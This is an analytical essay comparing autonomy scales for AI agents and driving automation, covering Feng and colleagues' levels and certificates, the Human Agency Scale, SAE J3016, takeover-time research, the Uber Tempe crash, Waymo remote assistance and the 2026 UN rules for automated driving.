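Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, and they are right that a developer can hold a very capable agent to a low level of autonomy. But the separation is harder to maintain when autonomy has to be measured. They propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which a tester sets a pass mark and first lets the agent try the tasks alone. An agent that passes counts as level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who can give approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed to pass.

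Two agents might pass the test only when someone is there to approve their actions, one because its developer built it to wait for permission before spending money, and the other because it keeps getting stuck. Both would be rated level 4, although the first could have finished alone. An agent that normally consults its user but carries on when nobody answers might even pass alone and be rated level 5. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it.

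The problem matters because they want to base a system of *autonomy certificates* on such measurements. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. Autonomy cases are based on the safety cases that developers write to show that a system is safe in a particular setting. The independent body might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the argument.

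Other developers and agents could then read the certificate before working with the agent. Feng and colleagues point out that a team of only level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would be waiting for instructions. A team of level 5 agents might hardly communicate, which would make it difficult to steer or audit. A certificate would also lapse when the agent changed. If a developer gave a certified agent a new tool for editing databases, she would have to repeat the procedure, though perhaps in a faster form.

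The certificates are attractive because they apply to an agent in a setting and not to a model. But they need evidence that an assisted evaluation doesn't provide, since the evaluation ends once the agent passes with a certain amount of help. For a certificate, the evidence has to rule out behaviour above the stated level, including on tasks the tester never tried. Limiting an agent's autonomy also doesn't necessarily limit the harm it can do. Feng and colleagues make this point themselves about company safety policies that use an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. If a level 4 agent can earn the same money after one click of approval, it's about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

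### Rating the person's part

The Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) rates how much a task needs a person, so a higher number means less autonomy for the AI. It has five levels. At H1, an AI agent handles the task alone. At H2, it needs a little human input to perform at its best. At H3, person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4, the agent can't complete the task without human input, and at H5 it can't function unless a person is involved throughout.

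The Stanford University researchers wrote the scale for a survey in which workers rated the tasks in their own jobs and AI experts rated what was feasible. They present it as a complement to the driving levels, which they consider "AI-first" because those levels start from what the machine does. H1 and H2 suit automation, and H3 to H5 suit *augmentation*, where the AI adds to what a person can do. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level isn't inherently better. Few people, for example, want to be continuously involved in copying figures between spreadsheets.

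Feng and colleagues' scale describes what the developer lets the agent do, whereas Shao and colleagues' Human Agency Scale, which looks like the same scale in reverse, describes what the task requires of the person. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", without mentioning agency in the question. The definition of H3 also requires the partners to outperform either one working alone. If a person and an agent shared a task equally but did it worse than the agent alone, the arrangement would have no obvious place on the scale.

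Feng and colleagues put Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, at level 4 because it works alone and turns to the user when it gets stuck or needs approval. The simplest way to convert this to the Human Agency Scale is to subtract it from six, which gives H2. That's about right for some tasks. Suppose the online shop asks Devin to update outdated software behind its website, and automatic tests check whether the site still works. The developer only has to look over the result, so the task is H2, or perhaps H1.

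Then suppose the shop asks Devin, with the same settings, to redesign the page that explains its returns policy. Someone has to decide what the policy should be, find out which customers it confuses, and judge whether the new page is clearer. Devin can't find most of this in the code, so the task is probably H4. Devin's autonomy level is the same for both tasks, but the person's part has grown from a quick check to a large share of the work. A company that deployed Devin at level 4 for both tasks would leave out much of the human input the second one needs.

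Even Devin's place on Feng and colleagues' scale, which dates from June 2025, may change. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, describes coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex with settings for several degrees of autonomy. Osmani thinks it is normal for an engineer to switch between these settings during a day, or even during one task.

### Two axes instead of one

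On the ten-level scale, the human loses control as the machine gains it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long objected to this. He puts human control and automation on separate axes, so a design can score high on both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture, sees the result and can try again. A piano gives the player a great deal of control with no automation. An airbag inflates automatically with no human control, because nobody could decide to inflate it in time.

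The camera is a persuasive example, but it helps that a bad photograph is easy to retake. An email assistant could work similarly if it wrote several drafts for the clerk to compare and let her cancel a message for a minute after sending it. She would then have more automation than with a blank window, and arguably more control. It's harder to see how both could be high for a single irreversible action, such as a refund, because either the clerk or the assistant makes the final decision. Much of the apparent conflict goes away if the automation and the control apply to different functions, which would also fit Parasuraman and colleagues' model.

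Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, use a different pair of axes, based on what they see as two meanings of "autonomy". *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. A machine with little of either is a burden to its operators. Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle means trusting it too much, while restricting a capable one wastes some of its ability. NASA did the latter with the early Mars rovers, which it controlled closely through a large team of engineers because a failure would have been so expensive. ExxonMobil's separate ratings for capability and permission make a similar distinction. Bradshaw and colleagues add that a machine with plenty of both can still cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it is doing or when it will finish.

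*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* describes Simmler and Frischknecht's 2021 taxonomy as separating which tasks a machine performs from how independently it performs them. The shop's automatic responder would be fully automated but have hardly any independence, because it only follows fixed rules.

Initiative is missing from all of these schemes. Johnson and colleagues point out that on the original ten-level scale only the person can ask for options, so the person always initiates the exchange. The grid in *Human-AI Collaboration* pairs initiative with autonomy, which here means the size of the AI's task. In Instruction, which is low on both, the user asks the email assistant for one thing at a time and learns from the answers how to ask better. In Delegation, the user hands over a whole category of routine messages. In Assistance, the assistant does small tasks without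 being asked, such as pointing out that an angry customer has waited four days for a reply. Co-creation is high on both and suits work that needs several perspectives.

The grid also describes how arrangements develop. A user who has worked out through Instruction exactly how she wants a task done can move to Delegation. She then no longer sees how the AI produces the work, so the paper recommends that she review at least a sample of it. The four patterns assume that the user is an expert who can recognise bad output, so they would suit the shop's clerk much better than its customer, who cannot tell whether the chatbot has stated the returns policy correctly.

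### One person and many agents

Most of these schemes describe one person working with one system. Osmani argues that this no longer fits software engineering, where one developer may direct many agents. In his view, most arguments about autonomy mix up two questions: how much the developer lets a single agent do on its own, and how well she coordinates many. He therefore adds an axis for *orchestration*, which runs from one agent, through several that work in isolation from each other, to a system that assigns queued jobs to agents and calls the developer only when something fails.

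A single scale doesn't account for the limits of the developer's attention. If she has one agent that asks for approval six times an hour, she has ten minutes for each request, which is plenty. If she starts twenty such agents, she gets 120 requests an hour, or one every thirty seconds. Each agent has the same level of autonomy, and on paper she still approves everything, but she can't read most of what she approves. Osmani calls this "approval fatigue" and observes that after a while all approvals feel the same.

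One remedy is to let another agent give the approvals, which Codex already offers for some actions. Feng and colleagues' scale also allows an AI to be the user, because it defines the user as whoever made the request. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot the specialist's user. An agent could therefore be at level 1, with an operator who controls its every step, even if that operator is another AI. The definition is consistent, and it's convenient for engineers who are building systems out of many agents, but it means that level 1 doesn't guarantee human control.

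Osmani would rely less on approvals and more on evidence, such as automatic tests and screenshots that the agents produce as they work. For an agent that pursues a goal unsupervised, he insists on a stopping condition that a machine can measure, such as a page responding within one second, rather than a goal like "improve the user experience". This works best for tasks with clear tests, so the returns page would remain a problem.

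The older scales also have no place for the authority to direct other agents. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* distinguishes four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller tasks, starting new tasks, and changing who takes part and how they work together. Its five levels run from AL0, a passive tool with none of these, to AL4, an orchestrator with all four. The researchers match AL4 to levels 8 to 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This is a strange match because the computer tells the person less and less at those levels, and at level 10 it ignores the person. AL4 is supposed to leave people with oversight, and someone overseeing a team of agents needs more information from them than someone using only one.

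### Are levels a sound idea?

Some critics would give up levels altogether. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the retired officers, technologists and academics on the task force agreed unanimously that the definitions were irrelevant to the department's real problems. The task force thought people had misread Sheridan's levels as stages through which a vehicle should develop. A mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change from moment to moment.

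A drone might hold its altitude by itself while one operator steers its camera and another approves any change of route. If the drone loses its radio link, it may have to do all three tasks itself. No single autonomy level describes the drone before the link fails, and any level assigned to the whole mission would be wrong for part of it.

Bradshaw and colleagues agree with the task force but also object, more fundamentally, that levels divide up work that people and machines do together. They ask what could be more troublesome to a team in a fast-moving situation than a colleague who does her own tasks perfectly but can't coordinate with anyone. A designer using a level scale will tend to ask how to make the machine more independent, when the team may need it to give better warnings. Johnson and colleagues found an example of this problem in the original ten-level scheme. At level 6 the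 computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", so she must be watching while it works, but the list of functions gives her no way to stop it. Sheridan and Verplank had listed the steps in sequence, and the need for a stop function becomes obvious only when one considers two parties acting at once.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a real order. A machine that can do every part of a task, but starts only when a person tells it to, is fully autonomous if autonomy means self-sufficiency and not at all autonomous if it means self-direction. It would fall somewhere in the middle of the ten-level scale. A machine's level also depends on the size of the task. In the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by a US defence research agency, some cars could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty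 road but only semi-autonomous at driving in a city.

Automation researchers have had much the same dispute. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened a journal's special issue with doubts about whether models based on levels of automation (LOAs) help designers, including the criticism that "some LOAs should not be used". Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed. They thought such models might not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and wanted research to move away from artificial laboratory tasks. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the model he had helped create, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

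The defenders have a fair point about the history, because many of the objections are to things that Sheridan and Verplank never proposed. They limited their scale to a single step, and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". The four-function model partly addresses the task force's complaint by giving each function its own level. It doesn't address interdependence, because four separate ratings leave out the information the person and the machine need to exchange.

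The other argument for levels is that people need a common language. Shao and colleagues call their scale a "shared language" for discussing automation and augmentation, and it let them put nearly the same question to workers in 104 occupations and to AI experts. Lawmakers need short labels even more, because a rule has to apply to some systems and not others, and the driving levels have given them a place to draw that line. Bradshaw and colleagues' account of interdependence would be very hard to turn into a statute, though it may well be the better guide for an engineer designing a drone's controls.

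But levels only work as a common language if people use the same scale. At level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer suggests something. At Feng and colleagues' level 4, the agent does nearly everything and asks for occasional approval. At H4 the agent can't succeed without a person, while at AL4 it runs a team of other agents. Osmani's level 4 is for a developer running many agents in parallel. Someone who hears that the shop's new assistant is "level 4" therefore learns almost nothing. A usable label would have to name the scale, the function and the conditions, such as "level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, for refunds under $20, while a supervisor is on duty". A lawyer and an engineer could both check whether that label was true.

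## What changes when control of a vehicle is shared?

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, calls the combination of an automation level and the conditions in which it applies a *usage specification*. An example is Level 3 in heavy traffic on motorways. For the first edition, in 2014, SAE took most of the scheme from levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added one for a car that can drive itself anywhere.

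The April 2021 edition, which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is still current. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN.

### The driving task and its limits

The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International divides it into six parts: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights, horn or gestures. Deciding whether, when and where to travel isn't part of the task, so a robotaxi passenger who chooses a destination does none of the driving.

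Watching and responding together make up *object and event detection and response*. If a cyclist rides out of a side street, the driver or the system has to notice her, recognise her as a cyclist, prepare to brake and then brake. A feature that can hold a car in its lane for an hour may be unable to do this reliably, so the standard treats it as a separate part of the task.

A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs some of the driving task continuously. Automatic emergency braking and brief steering corrections don't qualify, because they leave the driver's role unchanged. Conventional cruise control doesn't qualify either, because it holds a set speed regardless of what the car in front does. All three belong at Level 0, if they have a level at all. The levels therefore don't reflect how many lives emergency braking saves.

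The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. For example, the car might pull onto the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. A system that drives well in normal traffic may be unable to reach a minimal risk condition when a sensor breaks.

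Those conditions are the feature's *operational design domain*. They can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A narrow domain makes a high level much easier to reach. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

### From five questions to a level

Under the standard, a feature that continuously handles neither steering nor speed is at Level 0, and one that handles only one of them is at Level 1. A feature that handles both at once is at Level 2 if it doesn't also do all the detecting and responding. If it does, it is at Level 3 unless it also performs the fallback whenever necessary. A feature that does all of this is at Level 4 if it has a limited operational design domain and at Level 5 if it doesn't.

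| Level | What the feature does | Role of the person in the driver's seat | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No continuous part of the driving | Driver | The driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver, who does the rest and supervises | The driver, immediately |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver, who watches the road and supervises | The driver, immediately |
| 3 | All the driving, within its domain | Fallback-ready user | The user, after a request or an obvious fault |
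| 4 | All the driving and the fallback, within its domain | Passenger | The system |
| 5 | All the driving and the fallback, wherever a typical driver could manage | Passenger | The system |

The *fallback-ready user* is the least familiar of these roles. She must be qualified to drive and *receptive*, meaning that she will notice and respond to a request to take over, but she doesn't have to watch the road. SAE International compares the request to a fire alarm, which people notice without watching it. She must also notice some faults without a request. For example, she should take over if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, but she isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror.

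A user can take back control of the car sooner at Level 3 than at Level 4. A Level 3 system must hand over control as soon as the user asks, because she may have noticed a broken suspension that the system hasn't detected. A Level 4 system may delay the handover to finish a manoeuvre if the car is in a tight bend, or in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. Higher automation can therefore reduce a person's authority as well as her workload, which the table of levels doesn't make obvious.

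Suppose a commuter's car has several driving automation features. She drives through her village herself, at Level 0. On the main road she turns on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and moves to Level 1. On the motorway she adds lane centring and moves to Level 2. When traffic slows to a crawl, she turns on a Level 3 traffic jam feature and reads her email. At the office she gets out and sends the car to park itself, at Level 4. She is a driver at Levels 0 to 2, a fallback-ready user at Level 3 and a dispatcher at Level 4.

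A level of automation applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car, which is partly why SAE International advises against the phrase "automated vehicle". Separating the roles also solves a problem in Partnership on AI's vehicle case, which used one set of answers for a passenger who might or might not be driving.

### What a level doesn't establish

The manufacturer assigns a driving automation feature's level, such as Level 3, based on its own knowledge of the feature's design and testing. SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively identify or verify the level. The level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what role it gave the person, so a Level 5 feature would remain Level 5 even if it met one road it couldn't handle.

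This is reasonable for a vocabulary, since engineers need a name for a feature before it works properly, but it is a weak basis for reassurance. Two cars might behave almost identically on the same motorway, yet one is Level 2 because its manual tells the driver to supervise, and the other is Level 3 because its manufacturer promises a timely request to take over. That promise is important, but the level isn't evidence that the manufacturer can keep it. Feng and colleagues have proposed autonomy certificates for AI agents, which would at least have an outside body examine such claims.

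The person's role also does not depend on what she does. A Level 3 user who falls asleep in the driver's seat is no longer receptive, but under the standard she is still the fallback-ready user. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 is still the driver. The definition has to work this way, or every lapse of attention would turn a Level 3 feature into something else. As a result, a correctly classified car can be travelling down a motorway with nobody able to perform the fallback.

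The SAE levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system does, but not by quality or safety. SAE International describes them as *nominal* rather than *ordinal*, which means that the numbers are names and not ranks. It says that Level 4 isn't better than Level 2 or necessarily more sophisticated, and that fractions such as 2.5 are incorrect. SAE is right that a higher level isn't a sign of merit, as the airport shuttle shows. But the levels aren't purely nominal, because each step from Level 0 to Level 4 adds to what the system does, and the same document says the levels have "a step-wise progression".

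The standard defines technical roles, not legal ones. It defines a "driver" as someone who performs some of the driving or the fallback in real time, but a court may use the word differently when deciding who is liable for a crash.

### Acting together and taking turns

SAE International strongly discourages the word "control" because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority over the car. But the word is hard to avoid, because researchers who study people and machines use it in two terms that SAE's levels don't replace. In *shared control*, the person and the machine act on the same task at the same time. In *traded control*, they take turns doing the whole task, with a handover between them. In both terms, "control" means doing the driving, regardless of who is legally in charge.

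Levels 1 and 2 are forms of shared control. With adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, the car manages the speed while the driver steers. The division is less visible at Level 2, because the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and occasionally corrects the car. Level 3 is traded control, since the system does all the driving until the user takes over. Level 4 may also involve a handover at the end of a motorway, but the car has to stop safely on its own if the passenger ignores the prompt to take over.

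Level 2 also involves a handover, though a less obvious one. If a camera fails and the steering feature switches off, the driver must take over steering immediately. At Level 3, the system should continue driving for at least several seconds after it requests help. A Level 2 driver, who is supposed to be supervising, may therefore get less warning than a Level 3 user, who is allowed to read.

A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 metres every second while the people and systems in it work out who is driving. A chatbot that takes turns with its user seldom raises this problem. If a customer of an online shop leaves the chat to answer the door, the conversation waits. When the chatbot passes her to an employee, he can read the earlier messages before he replies.

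| Question | Level 2 car | Level 3 car | Shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts now? | Car and driver together | The car | Whoever's turn it is |
| Who takes over? | The driver | The fallback-ready user | The customer or an employee |
| With how much warning? | Possibly none | At least several seconds | Usually as long as they need |
| Can that person do it? | If she has been watching | If she is awake, receptive and able to drive | Usually, if she realises the answer is wrong |

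The last question is the one that a classification can't answer, because it depends on real people. Experiments and crash investigations provide better evidence.

### How long a takeover takes

It is difficult to choose a more precise allowance than "several seconds" because takeover times vary widely. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were quicker in urgent situations and after some practice.

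A warning time set at an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would be too short for a great many drivers, because an average doesn't show how long the slowest take. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in that time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers at that speed in a simulator, without an emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres. The result shows how much drivers vary when a system lets them choose their pace, though they might have been faster if they had had a reason to hurry.

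A fast response may also be a bad one. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!"*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. The drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control. Most takeover times are measured only up to the first touch of the wheel or pedal, so they leave out the time a driver needs to start driving well.

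Regulators still had to choose a minimum time, and UN Regulation No. 157, the 2020 rules for automated lane keeping, normally requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. That would be ample for the average driver in Zhang and colleagues' analysis but too short for the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's, so the automatic stop is essential. It also makes Levels 3 and 4 harder to tell apart, since a Level 3 car may be able to stop safely in most situations. SAE International classifies such a car as Level 3 as long as it sometimes needs the user to take over.

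Drivers probably perform somewhat better in all of these experiments than they would on the road. Participants in a simulator know that researchers are watching and that something is likely to happen. A commuter who has used a traffic jam feature two hundred times without a request to take over has much less reason to expect one.

### Whether the driver is watching

People watch the road less as they get used to a Level 2 feature, so slow responses can still be a problem even though the driver is supposed to be watching already. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed 20 drivers, half of whom had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a feature that manages both speed and lane position. After a month, those drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the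 start. They were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The sample is small, but the change appeared within weeks and in ordinary driving.

Manufacturers have responded with cameras that track the driver's eyes and alarms that sound when the driver needs to hold the wheel. These help keep drivers from looking away, but a driver can look at a hazard and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable system on a test track for about half an hour. At the end, a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane and the system didn't respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the object.

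The most troubling result for Level 2 is probably that the drivers who crashed were watching the road, which is what a monitoring camera checks for, but seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Part of the problem was that their trust didn't match the system's limits, and an alarm telling them to look at the road wouldn't have corrected that.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was running Uber's automated driving system with one employee in the driver's seat. Her job was to supervise the system and take over if it made a mistake.

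The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. It didn't recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay at this point to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the crash and didn't brake until after it.

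All four questions had poor answers. The system was driving, and the operator was supposed to take over when needed. She got a fifth of a second's warning, but people in the experiments took almost three seconds on average to take over. As the fallback, she needed to spot the danger herself, but she wasn't looking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so that the two wouldn't interfere with each other.

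The Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. That change made a lapse of attention more dangerous but would not have changed the car's automation level.

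Accounts of the crash disagree about the car's level of automation. Some put it at Level 3 and others at Level 4, while the operator's duties looked like those of a Level 2 driver. Under SAE International's rule, a test car takes the level that its manufacturer intends for the finished product, so a future Level 4 feature isn't classed as Level 2 just because a test driver must supervise it. The rule is consistent and useful to engineers describing a development programme, but it gives a dangerously wrong impression of that night, when the operator had to watch constantly. Anyone assessing a test should record both the intended level and the operator's actual duties.

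### People who help from elsewhere

Robotaxis have no one in the driver's seat, but they still get some human help. SAE International distinguishes *remote driving*, in which a person somewhere else steers or brakes in real time, from *remote assistance*, in which a person gives the car information or advice while the system keeps driving. If a car stops because of an object in its lane, a remote assistant might look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. A remote driver would move the car herself. Under SAE's standard, remote driving isn't automation, and a person who does it from the back seat is still a remote driver.

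The 2021 edition allows for a third remote role, the remote fallback-ready user. This person watches for requests from a Level 3 car with nobody in the driver's seat and drives it remotely when necessary. A service that occasionally depends on a remote user for the fallback is at Level 3, even if its passengers never notice any difference from a Level 4 robotaxi.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses remote assistance, which it calls fleet response. According to its 2024 description, the car sends a question to a person, who can answer it or suggest a path, while the car's own system stays responsible for the driving. This division is less clear when the advice is wrong. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction against a red light after a remote worker mistakenly told it to go, and an approaching moped rider fell. The system did the driving throughout, but the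 decisive mistake was the worker's. In the four-function model from automation research, the worker made the decision and the car carried it out.

Remote assistants can also handle only so many requests at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited. A software developer with twenty agents asking for approval has much the same problem. A car's level is the same whether its company has one assistant for five cars or one for fifty, so the level doesn't show whether help will arrive in time.

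Standards for remote support are still developing. The 2021 revision of SAE's levels of driving automation introduced the terms for it (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021). An ISO committee draft now covers the roles of remote monitors and remote assistants, but only for low-speed automated driving. It leaves out training, licensing and fitness to do the job, which matter to whether a remote assistant can give good advice.

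### Level 3 cars on sale

Cars with Level 3 features have been on the market since 2021, in small numbers and for use in narrow conditions. Honda leased 100 of its Legend saloons with a traffic jam feature in Japan. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and later raised the limit to 95. It also offered the feature in California and Nevada. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a similar feature in its 7 Series.

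The early commercial results were disappointing. In January 2026, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class for the time being because of weak demand and high costs. Buyers get a fairly small benefit for the price, since they can use the feature only in slow motorway traffic and must stay awake and ready to take over. The manufacturer has to build a system that can do all the driving and also hand control back safely. Level 2 features are cheaper because the driver remains the fallback, although the experiments suggest that drivers may not perform this role very well.

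### The 2026 UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (SAE Levels 3 to 5). China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) names China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan as joint leaders of the work. The forum approved two texts, as FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) notes. These are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which belong to different international agreements.

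Approval in June didn't immediately make either text binding on carmakers. The global technical regulation depends on national action. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into its own rules, and that a country that decides it can't do so gives the forum written notice. Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to its agreement object within six months of a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

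The new framework divides features mainly by the person's role in the fallback instead of by SAE's numbers. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that an ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user and an ADSF-2 feature doesn't. ADSF-1 is roughly Level 3, and ADSF-2 roughly covers Levels 4 and 5. Merging Levels 4 and 5 loses little, because they differ in their operational design domain, which a manufacturer has to describe anyway. The framework keeps the split between Levels 3 and 4 because it determines whether a particular person has to be ready to take over.

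Draft guidance had implied that the two kinds of feature could meet different standards for stopping safely, because one has a fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a correction that SAE proposed in April 2026. Under it, both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules when they leave their operating conditions. SAE also pointed out that a car with an ADSF-2 feature may well have people in it, though their presence doesn't make them the fallback.

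The UN still uses the SAE levels. Its separate rules for driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver supervises, treat those systems as Level 2 (UNECE, 2024). The text of the rules on EUR-Lex states that the systems never replace the driver, who remains responsible for control of the vehicle. The levels thus help show which set of rules covers a feature, but within those rules the roles of driver and system matter more.

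The approved rules rely more on evidence from the manufacturer than on a label. NHTSA lists a safety management system, testing, monitoring once the cars are on the road, and a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the tests as a combination of simulation, test tracks and real roads. This evidence partly fills the gap J3016 leaves by letting manufacturers assign their own levels. A regulator can examine the reasons for believing a car will stop safely, even if no test could conclusively verify its level.

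How an automated system should return the driving to a person remains unsettled. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed amendments on this, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Under these amendments, the system would suspend activities unrelated to driving when the handover began. If too little time remained for a handover, the system would have to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. These are sensible answers to how much warning a person gets and what happens if it isn't enough.

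The same proposal would require the user to be physically in a position to operate the controls, instead of requiring her to touch the steering wheel. This is fairer to drivers who use hand controls or other adaptations, and touching the wheel was never good evidence of attention. But being in the right position isn't good evidence either, as the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track study showed.

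## Who answers for the outcome?

A driver can be at the wheel and watching the road and still be unable to prevent a crash, yet the law may hold her responsible for it. Whether that is fair depends partly on the meaning of "responsible", which has at least four senses. She may have a *role* in the task, such as watching the road. She may have *caused* the outcome, she may deserve *blame* for it, or she may owe *compensation* for the loss.

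These can fall on different parties. Suppose the online shop uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice with new bank details arrives and seems to come from the firm that makes the shop's coats. The agent prepares a payment of $4,000, a clerk approves it along with dozens of others, and the money goes to a fraudster.

The clerk's role was to approve payments. Her approval helped cause the loss, but so did the forged invoice and the agent's failure to compare the bank details with those on file. The fraudster deserves most of the blame, and some may belong to the manager who had one clerk supervise twenty agents. The shop still owes its supplier $4,000, even if the owner never heard of the invoice.

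On Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents, this arrangement is at level 4, where the user approves consequential actions. The level describes only the clerk's role, so it would stay the same even if responsibility shifted. If the software company had promised to cover wrong payments, the company would bear the loss instead of the shop. If the clerk had ignored an instruction to ring suppliers about new bank details, she would deserve much more of the blame.

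### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can fairly answer for the actions of some machines. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which people have only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by explaining how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally explode.

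A machine that learns while it works upsets this division. Matthias describes an office tower's lift system that adjusts itself to traffic. In his example, it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since its installation. By the same reasoning, the building's operators couldn't have predicted it either. The delay wasn't an ordinary defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap* that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

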